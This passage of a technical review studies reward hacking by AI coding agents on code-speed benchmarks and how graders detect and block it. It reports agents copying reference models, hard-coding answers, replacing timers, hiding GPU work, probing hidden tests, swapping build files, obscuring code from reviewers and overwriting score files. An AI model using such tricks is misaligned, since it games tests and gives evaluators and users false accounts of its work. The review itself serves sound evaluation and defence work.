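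A program can also appear faster by shrinking the problem it solves. Li and colleagues found kernels that reduced settings such as the batch size (the number of examples processed together) or the dimensions of the data. A kernel that processes 16 examples will finish sooner than one that processes 128. The comparison is valid only if the grader ensures that both programs solve a problem of the same size.

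Poorly designed tasks make it easier for agents to skip computation. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks, according to Lange and colleagues. In some, the outputs were so small that rounding errors could dominate them. In others, the outputs hardly changed when the inputs did, so a kernel could ignore much of its input and still come close enough to the expected answer to pass.

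Some large speedups from skipping work are legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal by an ordinary matrix. The reference program performs a full matrix multiplication, but multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same result. Li and colleagues report a 64× speedup from this change. The shortcut works for any inputs of this form, whereas a kernel that returns a constant works only if the tests produce nearly constant answers.

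Some programs avoid the task without necessarily getting a false speedup. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes submissions that call an existing library instead of implementing a kernel, and others that include a new kernel but never run it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks, reports that the model sometimes copied the reference implementation. A plain copy should have a speedup of about 1×, so it exploits a reward for correctness more than a reward for speed. A library call may be truly fast, but the library's developers wrote the fast kernel.

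### Copying a model instead of training it

Agents also exploit graders on tasks other than writing kernels. One task in METR's RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems, is to make a training script run faster. METR reported in 2025 that models cheated on this task, and *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent attempt to repeat the finding with OpenAI's o3. Instead of speeding up the training, o3 copied the reference model that came with the task. Copying takes far less time than training, so the script appears to be much faster.

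The researcher who ran the replication suspected that o3 had misunderstood the task, and added a sentence to the prompt telling it to train its own model and not just copy the reference. o3 still cheated, and METR had also tried several prompt changes without much success.

In the version of the write-up on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt. The author checked only some of the logs by hand. The result is still strong evidence that o3 often cheated on this task, but it is little evidence of how often o3 would cheat on other tasks or how often current models would cheat on this one.

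Li and colleagues also used a prompt that told the model not to reuse earlier results or change the problem's settings. They concluded that prompting alone could not solve the stream problem, because the timer itself was faulty.

### Fitting the answer to known inputs

An agent that can see the test inputs, or the code that generates them, may rely on a pattern that users' data doesn't have.

One HPCAgent-Bench kernel searches a list for the first match. The agents could read a program that generated example inputs, and it always placed the only match in the same part of the list. Seven final programs by Qwen3.8-27B and five by Kimi-K2.7 searched that part first, which is fast and gives the right answer on every input from that generator, but returns the wrong match if the list has an earlier one. Budanaz and colleagues caught all twelve because their grader used a different generator, which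 always included an earlier match.

Another agent, Qwen3.8-27B, tried to discover inputs that it could not see. In its task, each number in a list depends on the number K places before it, and the best way to divide the work depends on K. The agent didn't know K or the length of the list, and the tool for scoring drafts returned only a speedup. It therefore submitted a program that slept for a time calculated from the hidden values. For example, if the baseline takes one second and the program sleeps for K seconds, a speedup of 0.2× reveals that K is 5.

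So even a single number can reveal information about a hidden test. The trick did not help the agent, because the final grade used new inputs, and its final program reached a speedup of only about 1×. Kimi-K2.7 reached 34.6× on the same kernel by writing code that handled different values of K properly.

Agents on PERFOPT-Bench fitted whole programs to the test procedure. Cui and colleagues noticed that a few speedups in their first round were far larger than normal optimisation could explain. In a typical case, the agent studied how the test code used the program, then rewrote the program to suit those tests without changing the test code. The highest speedup recorded from these shortcuts was 492.8×.

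The researchers then tightened the rules and ran the affected tasks again. The table shows the exploits and the valid speedups that replaced them:

| Agent stack | Task | Exploit | Valid speedup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | Text processor | Made-up answers | 11.9× |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Text processor | Made-up answers and altered output | 10.3× |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Sparse solver | Made-up answers | 13.1× |
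| OpenCode with Kimi-K2.6 | Sparse solver | Made-up answers | 1.0× |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Build settings | Bypassed the required behaviour | 1.1× |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | Build settings | Bypassed the required behaviour | 1.2× |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | Climate model | Substituted build files | None |

"Made-up answers" here means that the program produced the results the test expected without doing the general calculation. The largest valid speedup in the table is 13.1×, so the 492.8× score was at least 37 times the valid result that replaced it. The valid results came from new attempts rather than corrected timings of the old programs, so variation between attempts could explain part of the difference, though surely not most of it.

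Agents can cheat even on problems they are able to solve. Codex with GPT-5.5 cheated on the sparse solver, but reached a 13.1× speedup on the same task once the rules were clearer. Kimi-K2.6 had no valid gain on that task, so it may have cheated because it couldn't find a real optimisation.

The new rules suggest what some of the exploits looked like. One rule requires a dictionary, which stores values under names called keys, to return values that the test put into it, not values worked out from the keys. If the test always stored the number 17 under "item17", 18 under "item18", and so on, a program could read each number from its key without storing or finding anything. It would run the test very quickly but fail in real use, where values usually can't be worked out from their keys. Other rules forbid hard-coding the total running time or the hash (a short code calculated from the results)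 that the test uses.

### Replacing the build or using another device

A grader may time a different program from the one it is supposed to test. In PERFOPT-Bench, the agent supplies the script that builds its solution, which gives it some control over the files that the grader runs. OpenCode with GPT-5.5 substituted build files on the climate-model task and recorded a false speedup of 110×, which Cui and colleagues discarded. The other six agent stacks had valid speedups between 6.7× and 15.9×.

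Cui and colleagues do not explain the substitution in detail, but their later rules require the build script to compile the original test program separately, and forbid the agent to wrap that program in other code or rename its main function. Without such rules, a build script could link the optimised library to an altered test that did less work. Checking the library's source code would not reveal the altered test.

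Some SOL-ExecBench submissions contained machine code that the agent had compiled earlier and stored as a long string of text, which the program loaded when it ran. A reviewer who reads the source cannot tell what such a program does. Storing code this way does not make a program faster, and Lin and colleagues interpret it as an attempt to avoid review.

A program can also gain a false speedup by running on a different processor from the one being tested. HPCAgent-Bench has separate tests for CPUs and GPUs, but its AMD MI300A chip contains both. When Budanaz and colleagues left the GPU visible during CPU tests, two C programs loaded AMD's GPU software and ran the calculation on the GPU. The CPU and GPU share the same memory, so the programs did not have to copy the data.

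These programs did run on the machine, and a user who only wanted a quick answer might be happy with them. The speedup is false only as a measure of CPU code. If the benchmark compared one agent's GPU program with another's CPU program, it would mostly measure which agent had noticed the GPU. Gao and colleagues forbid the opposite substitution on CANN Bench, where a submission must run on Huawei's accelerator and may not pass the work to the CPU.

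### Which exploits are most common

The best breakdown by type comes from Lin and colleagues, who flagged 589 submissions while using agents to write fast solutions for SOL-ExecBench:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Work hidden in other GPU streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
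| All other types | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission appears under only one type. Of the flagged submissions, 44% used lower precision, and more than a third replaced the timing functions or hid work in other streams. Those two exploits are harder to defend as a reasonable reading of the task than lower precision is.

These shares would probably be quite different on another benchmark. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and Python makes it unusually easy to replace a timing function. The same trick would be much harder in a C program that the grader runs and times from a separate process. The figures also leave out undetected exploits, and some types may be much easier to detect than others.

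The stream exploit appeared in 2.5% of submissions to SOL-ExecBench but in 32.8% of the kernels that Li and colleagues examined. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers every submission by a group of agents and the second covers one model's kernels for 250 tasks. But the most likely reason for the gap is that Li's model trained on a grader that rewarded the exploit, while Lin and colleagues rejected the submissions in which they found it. An exploit that appears in only a few early attempts can become one of a model's main strategies if training keeps rewarding it.

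## Detecting false speedups, and telling them from legitimate specialisation

A false speedup of 1.5× is harder to notice than one of 492.8×, because it looks like ordinary good work. To catch both, benchmark designers check a submission's runtime, its source code and the record of how the agent wrote it.

### Checking runtimes and source code

When a runtime on SOL-ExecBench falls below the hardware limit, Lin and colleagues review both the submission and the limit. Budanaz and colleagues use a similar limit on HPCAgent-Bench and a second bound for implausibly large speedups.

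A false speedup can easily stay within these bounds. Suppose the hardware needs at least 50 microseconds to run a kernel, and the fastest legitimate version takes 200. A version that skips half the work might take 100 microseconds, which is still twice the minimum. Hardware limits mainly catch exploits that remove nearly all the work, or that start from code already close to the limit.

A static scan searches source code for suspicious operations without running it. The scan for HPCAgent-Bench flags code that sleeps, reads a timer, reads or writes files, or loads more code while it runs. It is unlikely to flag the twelve programs that searched one part of a list first, because their only unusual feature was an assumption about where the match would be. It can also flag legitimate programs that need to load a library or read a file, so Budanaz and colleagues inspect flagged submissions by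 hand.

Timing a program again on fresh inputs tests more directly for stored answers, and it reduced one HPCAgent-Bench speedup from 5,309× to 20×. It would not have exposed the twelve list-searching programs if the fresh inputs had come from the generator that the agents could read. Fresh inputs also don't expose a program that replaces the clock or secretly uses another processor, because its false gain doesn't depend on the inputs.

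### Language models and people as reviewers

A language model can recognise an exploit that nobody has written a rule for. On SOL-ExecBench, a model reads every submission before it runs and looks for patterns that simpler checks may miss, such as disguised caching. People also review any kernel that might become a new scoring baseline.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested such reviewers on programming tasks they built so that an agent could easily hard-code the test answers or edit the test files. They compared human review with language-model judges, held-out tests and a check for edited test files. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little.

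That result may not carry over to speed benchmarks, where many cases are ambiguous. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a less encouraging test by Deshpande and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits. The test used 517 recorded attempts and covered 54 types of exploit.

False accusations are a problem too, especially when exploits are rare. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks, some of which involved speeding up databases or GPU kernels. Language models reviewed all 2,912 attempts, and people checked every finding, confirming that the model had tried to exploit the grader or the task in 38 attempts. A reviewer that wrongly accused 5% of the honest attempts would have added about 144 false cases. The human checks remove false accusations, but they can't recover exploits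 that the language models missed.

Human reviewers can also read the agent's *trajectory*, the record of its commands, edits and messages. If the final code contains an odd shortcut, the trajectory may show that the agent studied the test program and built the shortcut around it. Cui and colleagues read trajectories on PERFOPT-Bench after an automated screen flagged suspicious results. They also wrote instructions requiring an independent reviewer to check for hard-coded answers, reduced workloads, altered timing functions and code that works only on public examples.

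Detecting false speedups takes a lot of work. Cui and colleagues had one performance expert review the suspicious cases rather than every attempt. Because the review began with extreme speedups, it could easily have missed smaller false gains.

The expert found shortcuts most often in agents that used GPT-5.5, and those shortcuts were also the easiest to verify. The expert found no comparable evidence in the trajectories examined for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 may exploit tests more often, or exploits may be easier to recognise in its trajectories. Cui and colleagues sensibly present the difference between models as an observation from a limited audit, not as a measured rate.

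### GSO's hack detector

GSO's designers added a language-model reviewer, HackDetector, in November 2025. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, explain that correctness tests can check what a patch does but not its intent. HackDetector uses a written rubric to compare the agent's patch with the developer's patch and the tests.

Shetty and Jain ask GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, for several independent verdicts on each patch, with reasons. The majority verdict becomes the label. If K is the number of verdicts, then

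confidence = votes for the majority verdict / K.

Four votes out of five for "reward hack" would give a confidence of 0.8.

Voting helps when the reviewer makes occasional random mistakes. If each verdict has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. But all five verdicts come from the same model with the same rubric. If the rubric leads the model to misread a certain kind of patch, it may make the same mistake five times and report a confidence of 1.

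Comparing the agent's patch with the developer's can make an exploit obvious, for instance when the developer rewrote a slow C routine and the agent stored the routine's answers. But a large difference doesn't prove an exploit, because a better solution can look very different from the developer's, as o4-mini's did on the Pillow task.

To tune the detector, Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of patches it had flagged as hacks. These checks can show how often the detector flags an honest patch, but not how many hacks it misses, because missed hacks never enter the sample. Estimating that number would also require checking a random sample of the patches the detector accepted.

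Shetty and Jain report that, on average, 30% of a model's solutions were reward hacks. Correctness tests caught many of these, apparently leaving 18% of attempts as hacks that passed. In the opening summary of their post, they instead write that "up to 30%" of a model's attempts are hacks that the tests do not catch. The first account is more detailed and probably more accurate.

GSO's leaderboard now has a "Hack-Adjusted" column, which penalises detected hacks. You can't calculate the adjusted score by subtracting 18 points, because a patch that exploits the tests counts as a success only if it also reaches 95% of the developer's speed. Suppose an agent has 45 successes on the 102 tasks, and 18 of its patches are exploits that pass the tests. Its score stays at 44.1% if none of the 18 is among the successes and falls to 26.5% if all of them are.

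The leading agents are only a few successes apart, so a few verdicts could change their order. Shetty and colleagues released GSO's evaluation logs and transcripts in December 2025, so other researchers can examine the attempts.

### What the gap between public and private scores measures

A different approach is to compare an agent's score on tests it can see with its score on tests it can't. Zhao and colleagues do this in SpecBench, which has 30 tasks ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. It measures correctness rather than speed. The visible tests check individual features, and the hidden tests check combinations of those features that the task description also requires. The *reward hacking gap* is

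gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can reveal blatant exploits. In one task, the agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which its own "compiler" then used to look up each program's output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

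Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits to be rare, and most gaps between visible and hidden test scores have other causes. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but failed when combined. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate. "Reward hacking gap" is therefore a misleading name for much of what it measures.

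SpecBench also reports results for another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers never used SpecBench's tests, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The agent can't have exploited visible tests that played no part in its work, so this gap comes from a difference in what the two sets of tests cover.

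OWE-Bench gives similar evidence on a larger scale. Scores averaged 18 points higher on the cases given to agents than on hidden cases, across the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two. Even if all 38 exploit attempts had occurred on those tasks, with a gap of 100 points each, they would explain less than two of the 18 points. Much of the gap reflects solutions that failed to generalise. Two tasks deliberately used practice data from a different domain, and without them the average gap was 12 points.

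Zhao and colleagues define two further metrics for optimisation tasks in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that they include as an appendix to *SpecBench*. The *hacking rate* is the share of runs that improve the public measure without improving the private one. The *hacking gap* is the relative improvement on the public measure minus the relative improvement on the private one.

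One study tested agents on 43 KernelBench tasks. The public test measured the speedup of a kernel run on its own, and the private test measured the speedup in training a full model that used the kernel. The study counted a run as reward hacking if the public speedup was above 1× and the private speedup was at most 1×, or if the private test failed. By this rule, 73.8% of the runs were hacks. On ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of harder algorithm problems, the rate was 46.8%.

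The private test can expose real exploits. For example, an agent may speed up a kernel by turning off the calculation of gradients, which a neural network needs to learn. The kernel then looks fast on its own but is useless for training.

But a legitimately optimised kernel can fail the same test. Suppose a kernel accounts for 1% of the training time and an agent makes it twice as fast. Training that took 100 seconds now takes 99.5, a speedup of 1.005×. If each training measurement has independent noise of 1%, the measured speedup will be 1× or less about 36% of the time, and the rule will misclassify the optimisation as a hack.

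The hacking gap is no better in this example. The kernel improved by 100% and the training by 0.5%, so the gap is 0.995, which is higher than the average for any of the three models tested (0.696 to 0.959). The 73.8% rate is good evidence that gains on isolated kernels often don't improve training, but much weaker evidence that agents exploited the benchmark in three quarters of the runs.

Zhao and colleagues also had agents review their own work for signs of reward hacking, but the results were too inconsistent to give much reason to rely on self-review. When agents did this after each new best score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. When reviews happened at random instead, a 15% chance of one after each step reduced the KernelBench rate to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% brought no improvement.

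### Why the reported rates cannot be ranked

The rates of suspected or confirmed exploitation in these studies range from about 0.5% to more than 70%, but they count different things:

| Source | Reported rate | Unit | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 14.5% (589 cases) | Submitted kernels | Rejection after runtime checks and language-model review |
| Budanaz and colleagues | 0.5% (54 of 10,633) | Graded submissions | A flag that leads to manual inspection |
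| Cole and colleagues | 1.3% (38 of 2,912) | Whole attempts at a task | An exploit attempt, successful or not |
| Shetty and Jain | 30% on average | Solutions to GSO tasks | A majority verdict by GPT-5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 73.8% on KernelBench | Optimisation runs | A public gain without a private gain |

An exploit rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission. If an agent makes 100 attempts with 20 submissions each, and ten of those attempts contain two exploits each, the rate is 10% of attempts but 1% of submissions. Lin and colleagues count submissions, so their 14.5% could come from many agents that cheated occasionally or from a few that cheated persistently.

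The definitions differ just as much. Without the lower-precision cases, the rate for SOL-ExecBench would be about 8%. HPCAgent-Bench allows submissions to use any precision as long as the output is accurate enough, so using lower precision might not be flagged there.

HPCAgent-Bench's 54 flagged cases are not confirmed exploits either, since a flag only starts an inspection. Some exploits may also never be flagged, because a benchmark can record programs like the twelve list-searching ones as simply incorrect.

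OWE-Bench counts an attempt to exploit the grader even if it gains nothing, as when GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to guess the hidden numbers used to generate private test data. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned a score above zero, and Cole and colleagues then set those scores to zero. All 38 are relevant to judging an agent's conduct, but only the eight are relevant to measuring distorted scores.

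The tasks and models also affect the rates. SOL-ExecBench's agents wrote Python, in which a program can easily replace the timer. HPCAgent-Bench tested three open-weight models, which could not report their own times to the grader. OWE-Bench tested 14 models on tasks lasting hours, with a final grader they could not query. A low rate may mean that the agents behaved well, that the benchmark offered few openings, or that the reviewers missed some cases.

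A fair comparison would give the same agents the same tasks, apply one definition to every attempt, and hand-check a random sample of the attempts that no detector flagged. Until someone does this, there is no basis for calling SOL-ExecBench's agents eleven times as dishonest as OWE-Bench's.

### When tuning to a workload is good engineering

Engineers often make a program fast for the inputs they expect. In profile-guided optimisation, for example, a compiler uses a record of which parts of a program run most often and arranges the machine code to favour them. The program still gives correct results on other inputs, although it may run a little slower on some of them.

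Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts they found resemble this practice. By their criterion, a legitimate optimisation should keep a similar benefit when equivalent inputs replace the original ones. This test is useful, but its result depends on which inputs count as equivalent.

Suppose a sorting routine takes equally long on every list. A new version adds a fast path that handles lists already in order 100 times as fast, but the extra check makes all other lists take 1% longer.

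| Share of lists already in order | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99× |
| 10% | 1.10× |
| 50% | 1.96× |
| 90% | 9.1× |
| 100% | 100× |

Suppose a patch speeds up a sorting routine only on lists that are already in order, and the benchmark contains only such lists. Replacing them with other ordered lists preserves the whole gain, while replacing them with shuffled lists removes it. Unless the task says what the routine is for, it isn't obvious which replacement is right. A company whose lists are nearly always in order would want this patch, and Python's own sorting routine also takes advantage of stretches that are already in order.

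Shetty and colleagues view input-specific fast paths on GSO less favourably. They class them as "lazy optimizations", along with needless changes to compiler flags, and report that o4-mini made lazy changes of some kind in 30% of its trajectories. A lazy change isn't necessarily an exploit, since a useless compiler flag gives no false speedup and a fast path may help real users. But GSO's prompt prohibits tuning code to the particular test inputs, so a fast path that recognises only those inputs breaks the rules.

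Reduced precision almost always passes the criterion. If 16-bit arithmetic makes a kernel twice as fast on one set of numbers, it will usually do the same on another set of the same size. The criterion therefore can't replace an accuracy requirement.

New inputs can still reveal precision problems if they cover a wider range of values. The standard 16-bit floating-point format can't hold a number above 65,504. A kernel that squares its inputs in this format will work on numbers between 0 and 1 but overflow on 300, whose square is 90,000. A benchmark whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1 would miss the overflow.

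A hard-coded answer normally fails the criterion, on either correctness or speed. The C compiler built from a table fails as soon as it receives a new program. A more careful agent could store answers to the known inputs and keep the old code for everything else. That program would pass every correctness test on new inputs but lose its speedup on them, so the grader has to time the program on new inputs as well as check its answers.

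Stored answers are legitimate when they cover every input the program may receive. A byte has only 256 possible values, so storing the result for each one in a table is a common and general optimisation. Changing the input byte does not affect the lookup's speed.

The criterion also misses exploits that don't depend on the inputs. For example, a program that replaces the timer will appear equally fast on any workload. Passing Cui's test is good evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't prove that the speedup is real.

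The HPCAgent-Bench program that combined caching with a real optimisation fails the criterion, because most of its gain disappeared on new inputs. The fairest score is the 20× speedup that remained, and evaluators can assign it without deciding whether the agent meant to cheat.

Some cases remain unclear even when the code and the trajectory are available. One OWE-Bench task asked agents to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs rather than the interpreter that runs them, and measured its progress only on those programs. This could be sensible engineering for a device that runs nothing else, but it doesn't serve the goal of making MicroPython faster for its users. Cui and colleagues are right that benchmark designers must decide whether to measure speed on one workload or across a family of workloads, and they should tell the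 agent which.

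## Building a grader that is hard to exploit

When a grader blocks an exploit, reviewers don't have to find it. Budanaz and colleagues built HPCAgent-Bench with this in mind, as did Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) with *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, 18 of them about speed. In each speed task, the agent receives a real library whose fast routines the researchers have removed, and it must speed up the remaining slow ones without changing their output. One of the libraries is BoringSSL, which handles encryption. A submission that speeds up its function for AES, a standard encryption method, must get past most of the defences a grader can have.

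### Building and running the submission

When the agent stops, the grader copies the agent's files into a new container and rebuilds the library from source, so any compiled program the agent left behind has no effect. The grader also builds its own timing program and confirms that the function it times is the one the library calls. Otherwise, an agent could speed up a copy of the function that only the test uses.

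A clean build doesn't show whether an agent copied its code, so agents have no internet access during the optimisation tasks except to the model itself. Zeng and colleagues also removed the versions of each routine written for other processors. For one text-encoding library, they checked what share of the agents' new lines appear word for word in the original project. The median was 9% and the maximum 21%. These figures include ordinary lines that match by chance. The researchers acknowledge that this check would miss copied code with renamed variables.

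The grader builds and runs the code under a user account with few privileges, which can neither write the file that holds the score nor read the expected outputs. Early versions lacked some of these protections. When the researchers attacked those versions, a background process on one task overwrote the score with a pass, and a program on another task read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 tests. Before calculating the score, the grader now also stops any process the agent has left running.

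### Keeping the clock out of reach

Limiting a submission's privileges doesn't help much if it runs in the same process as the grader, so the clock and the expected outputs should be in a separate process.

The base code needs the same protection, since slowing it down also raises the measured speedup. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found KernelBench's base code in memory and made it do extra matrix multiplications before each timed call. The measured speedup was 93,862×. Running the base code and the agent's code in separate processes prevents this.

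A graphics processor may still be working when the call that started it returns. The HPCAgent-Bench judge waits for the graphics processor and any parallel CPU threads to finish before stopping the timer.

The grader has to wait for every stream to finish, not just the main one. Gao and colleagues found that different versions of their profiling software do not reliably record all the streams on Huawei's chip, so CANN Bench restricts submissions that use several. This is safer but limits a legitimate way of making kernels faster.

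Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench, a stricter replacement for KernelBench's grader, for kernels that run on Nvidia's processors. It can test a kernel's forward pass and its backward pass, which calculates the gradients used in training. A kernel that gains speed by leaving out the gradients should fail the backward-pass test. However, Budanaz and colleagues list robust-kbench as having no hidden inputs and no final grade on new inputs.

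### Fresh inputs and two secret seeds

The grader for the AES function generates its inputs when grading begins. It checks correctness on one set and measures speed on another, so an answer stored during the check is useless during the timing. It also changes the inputs slightly on every timed call. The researchers added this step after one of their own attacks stored answers between calls and reached a 194× speedup, compared with 38× for the reference solution.

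A grader should also check the outputs of timed calls. Otherwise, a program could count its calls and stop doing the work after the correctness check. HPCAgent-Bench rotates its timed runs through several sets of inputs, and a program that returns the previous call's result fails a later check.

Fresh inputs don't prevent exploits if the right answer hardly depends on them. Programs that ignored their input had passed 18 of the tasks HPCAgent-Bench took from older collections. HPCAgent-Bench repaired those tasks and now checks every new kernel for the same fault.

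Agents also need to measure their progress, but practice scores can reveal information about the test. HPCAgent-Bench therefore generates the inputs for practice scores from one secret *seed* (a number that determines what a random generator produces) and the inputs for the final grade from another. The practice tool returns only a speedup, never the program's output.

Using two seeds doesn't protect against a predictable generator, because both sets of inputs will follow the same pattern. Budanaz and colleagues graded 84 answers to the list-search kernel with a stricter generator that adds an earlier match to every list, and 33 failed on that match. In later runs with that generator, all seven answers were correct, with speedups of 2.6–56×. Seven answers are a small sample, but they suggest that agents can write the general version when they gain nothing by guessing the match's position.

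### How much numerical error to allow

An encryption function must produce exactly the right bits, and 16 of the 18 optimisation tasks in *Multi-step SWE* require an exact match. Requiring an exact match would be too strict for most numerical code, because a computer rounds after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions.

An exact-match rule would reject many good optimisations, because a parallel sum has to change the order of the additions. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can give different results without either having a bug. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

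HPCAgent-Bench allows a larger error for longer sums. For a sum of ℓ terms, the fixed part of the allowance is at least

ε × √ℓ × (largest value in the reference output).

Here ε is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format, about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. In the worst case, every rounding error goes in the same direction and the total error grows in proportion to ℓ. If the errors go up and down independently, they partly cancel and the total error typically grows in proportion to √ℓ. For a million terms, the two rules differ by a factor of 1,000.

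*Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives error bounds that grow with the square root in this way. These bounds assume that rounding errors behave like random numbers, which isn't always true. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) notes that such bounds are only a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding.

If each output is the sum of a million 32-bit numbers and the largest output is 1,000, the rule allows an error of about 0.12. The benchmark adds 0.1% of each output's own reference value to this allowance.

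| Agent's program | Reference | Result | Allowed error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds in a different order | 1,000 | 1,000.05 | 1.12 | Accept |
| Adds in a different order, and large terms cancel | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | Accept |
| Skips terms worth 1% of the total | 1,000 | 990 | 1.12 | Reject |
| Returns zero without adding anything | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 | Accept |

Without the √ℓ rule, the allowance in the second row would be 0.00002, and the grader would reject a correct program. If the rule used ℓ instead of √ℓ, the allowance in the third row would be about 120, and the grader would accept a program that had lost a tenth of the total.

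The last row shows a weakness: the grader can't distinguish a correct value near zero from one the program never calculated. A second check on the whole output helps if many values are wrong. It takes the square root of the summed squared errors and limits it to 0.1% of the same measure for the reference output. Suppose the reference output has one value of 1,000 and 9,999 values of 1, and a program gets each of the small ones wrong by 0.1. Every value is within its own allowance, but the program fails the second check because its combined error is 10 and the limit is about 1.

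The √ℓ rule is too loose for 16-bit numbers. Their ε is about 0.001 in the standard format, so with a million terms the allowance would be nearly as large as the largest output. For 16-bit formats, the benchmark instead assumes that a program adds numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Each of the million numbers then goes through 20 additions instead of up to a million. As *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) explains, the largest possible error grows with log₂ ℓ for this method and with ℓ for a running total. This assumption lowers the allowance to about 1% of the largest output.

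Budanaz and colleagues tested their grader's tolerance by corrupting each kernel's correct output in 17 ways. The grader accepted at most 2.1% of the wrong outputs for short loops and 7.0% for scientific kernels. The whole-output check, which they added after their main experiments, reduced the rate for scientific kernels to at most 3.2%. Correct programs built with strong compiler optimisation used less than 4% of the error that this check allows. The check could probably be stricter, although an agent's rewrite may legitimately change the rounding more than a compiler does.

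CANN Bench handles values near zero differently. If they fail its first check, it counts the agent's kernel's errors and runs the reference program on an ordinary processor at the same precision. The kernel passes if it makes at most twice as many errors as that run. This separates errors caused by the number format from those caused by the kernel, but it requires an extra run.

### Attacking the grader before agents do

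A designer can't list every exploit in advance. Zhong and colleagues had three frontier models attack 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. Without access to the graders' code, the models found exploits in 323 tasks (16%).

The researchers then automated the search for exploits and the repairs. Their *hacker–fixer loop* uses three agents:

1. The hacker tries to pass the grader without doing the task. It can read the grader's code and gets up to three attempts.
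2. If it succeeds, the fixer changes the grader to block the exploit.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the changed grader rejects its solution, the system undoes the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Tasks that use the same grading code also share fixes. On KernelBench, the final grader for one task contained fixes found on 13 other tasks and none from the task itself.

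All the agents in the loop used Gemini 3 Flash, except that on KernelBench a stored reference solution replaced the solver. The researchers tested the results with attacks and honest solutions by stronger models:

| Test | Original grader | After the loop | After relaxing two defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: published exploits that work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench: the model's own attacks that work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 0% |
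| KernelBench: the model's own attacks that work, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: published exploits that work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% | n/a |
| Terminal Bench: the model's own attacks that work, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% | n/a |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% | n/a |

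The hardened KernelBench grader initially rejected every legitimate solution because one of its defences blocked the standard PyTorch function for submitting a custom kernel. The loop didn't detect this because the reference solution doesn't use that function. After the researchers showed the fixer some of the rejected solutions, it relaxed two defences. The same relaxation did more harm on an earlier version of the grader, where it raised the success rate of published exploits from 5% to 41%.

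Zeng and colleagues also checked their repairs against reference solutions, so they ran a similar risk. They seem to have avoided serious problems, since 94.3% of agents' submissions in the optimisation tasks passed the correctness checks.

The loop is good at closing known holes, but the 0% figures for KernelBench don't show that few remain. The researchers collected the attacks once and ran the same kernels against every version of the grader, so the attackers could not adapt to the new defences. An attack also counted as successful only if it reached a speedup of at least 12×, so a false speedup of 5× would have counted as a failure, although it would be very valuable on most leaderboards. And the hacker inside the loop, which could read the grader's code, was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended.

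Terminal Bench was harder to protect because its tests vary more between tasks, so a repair to one task is less likely to help another. Some repairs also rejected legitimate solutions. In a task on fixing a statistical model, the fixer blocked fake results by comparing the program's gradients with a reference, but this check also rejected solutions that had sensibly changed the formula being optimised. If a solver passes once after a repair, that shows only that one legitimate approach still works.

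### What secrecy costs

The safest grader would give the agent no feedback until the end. To measure how much this would hurt performance, Budanaz and colleagues compared agents that had no practice scores and only one submission with agents that had more feedback.

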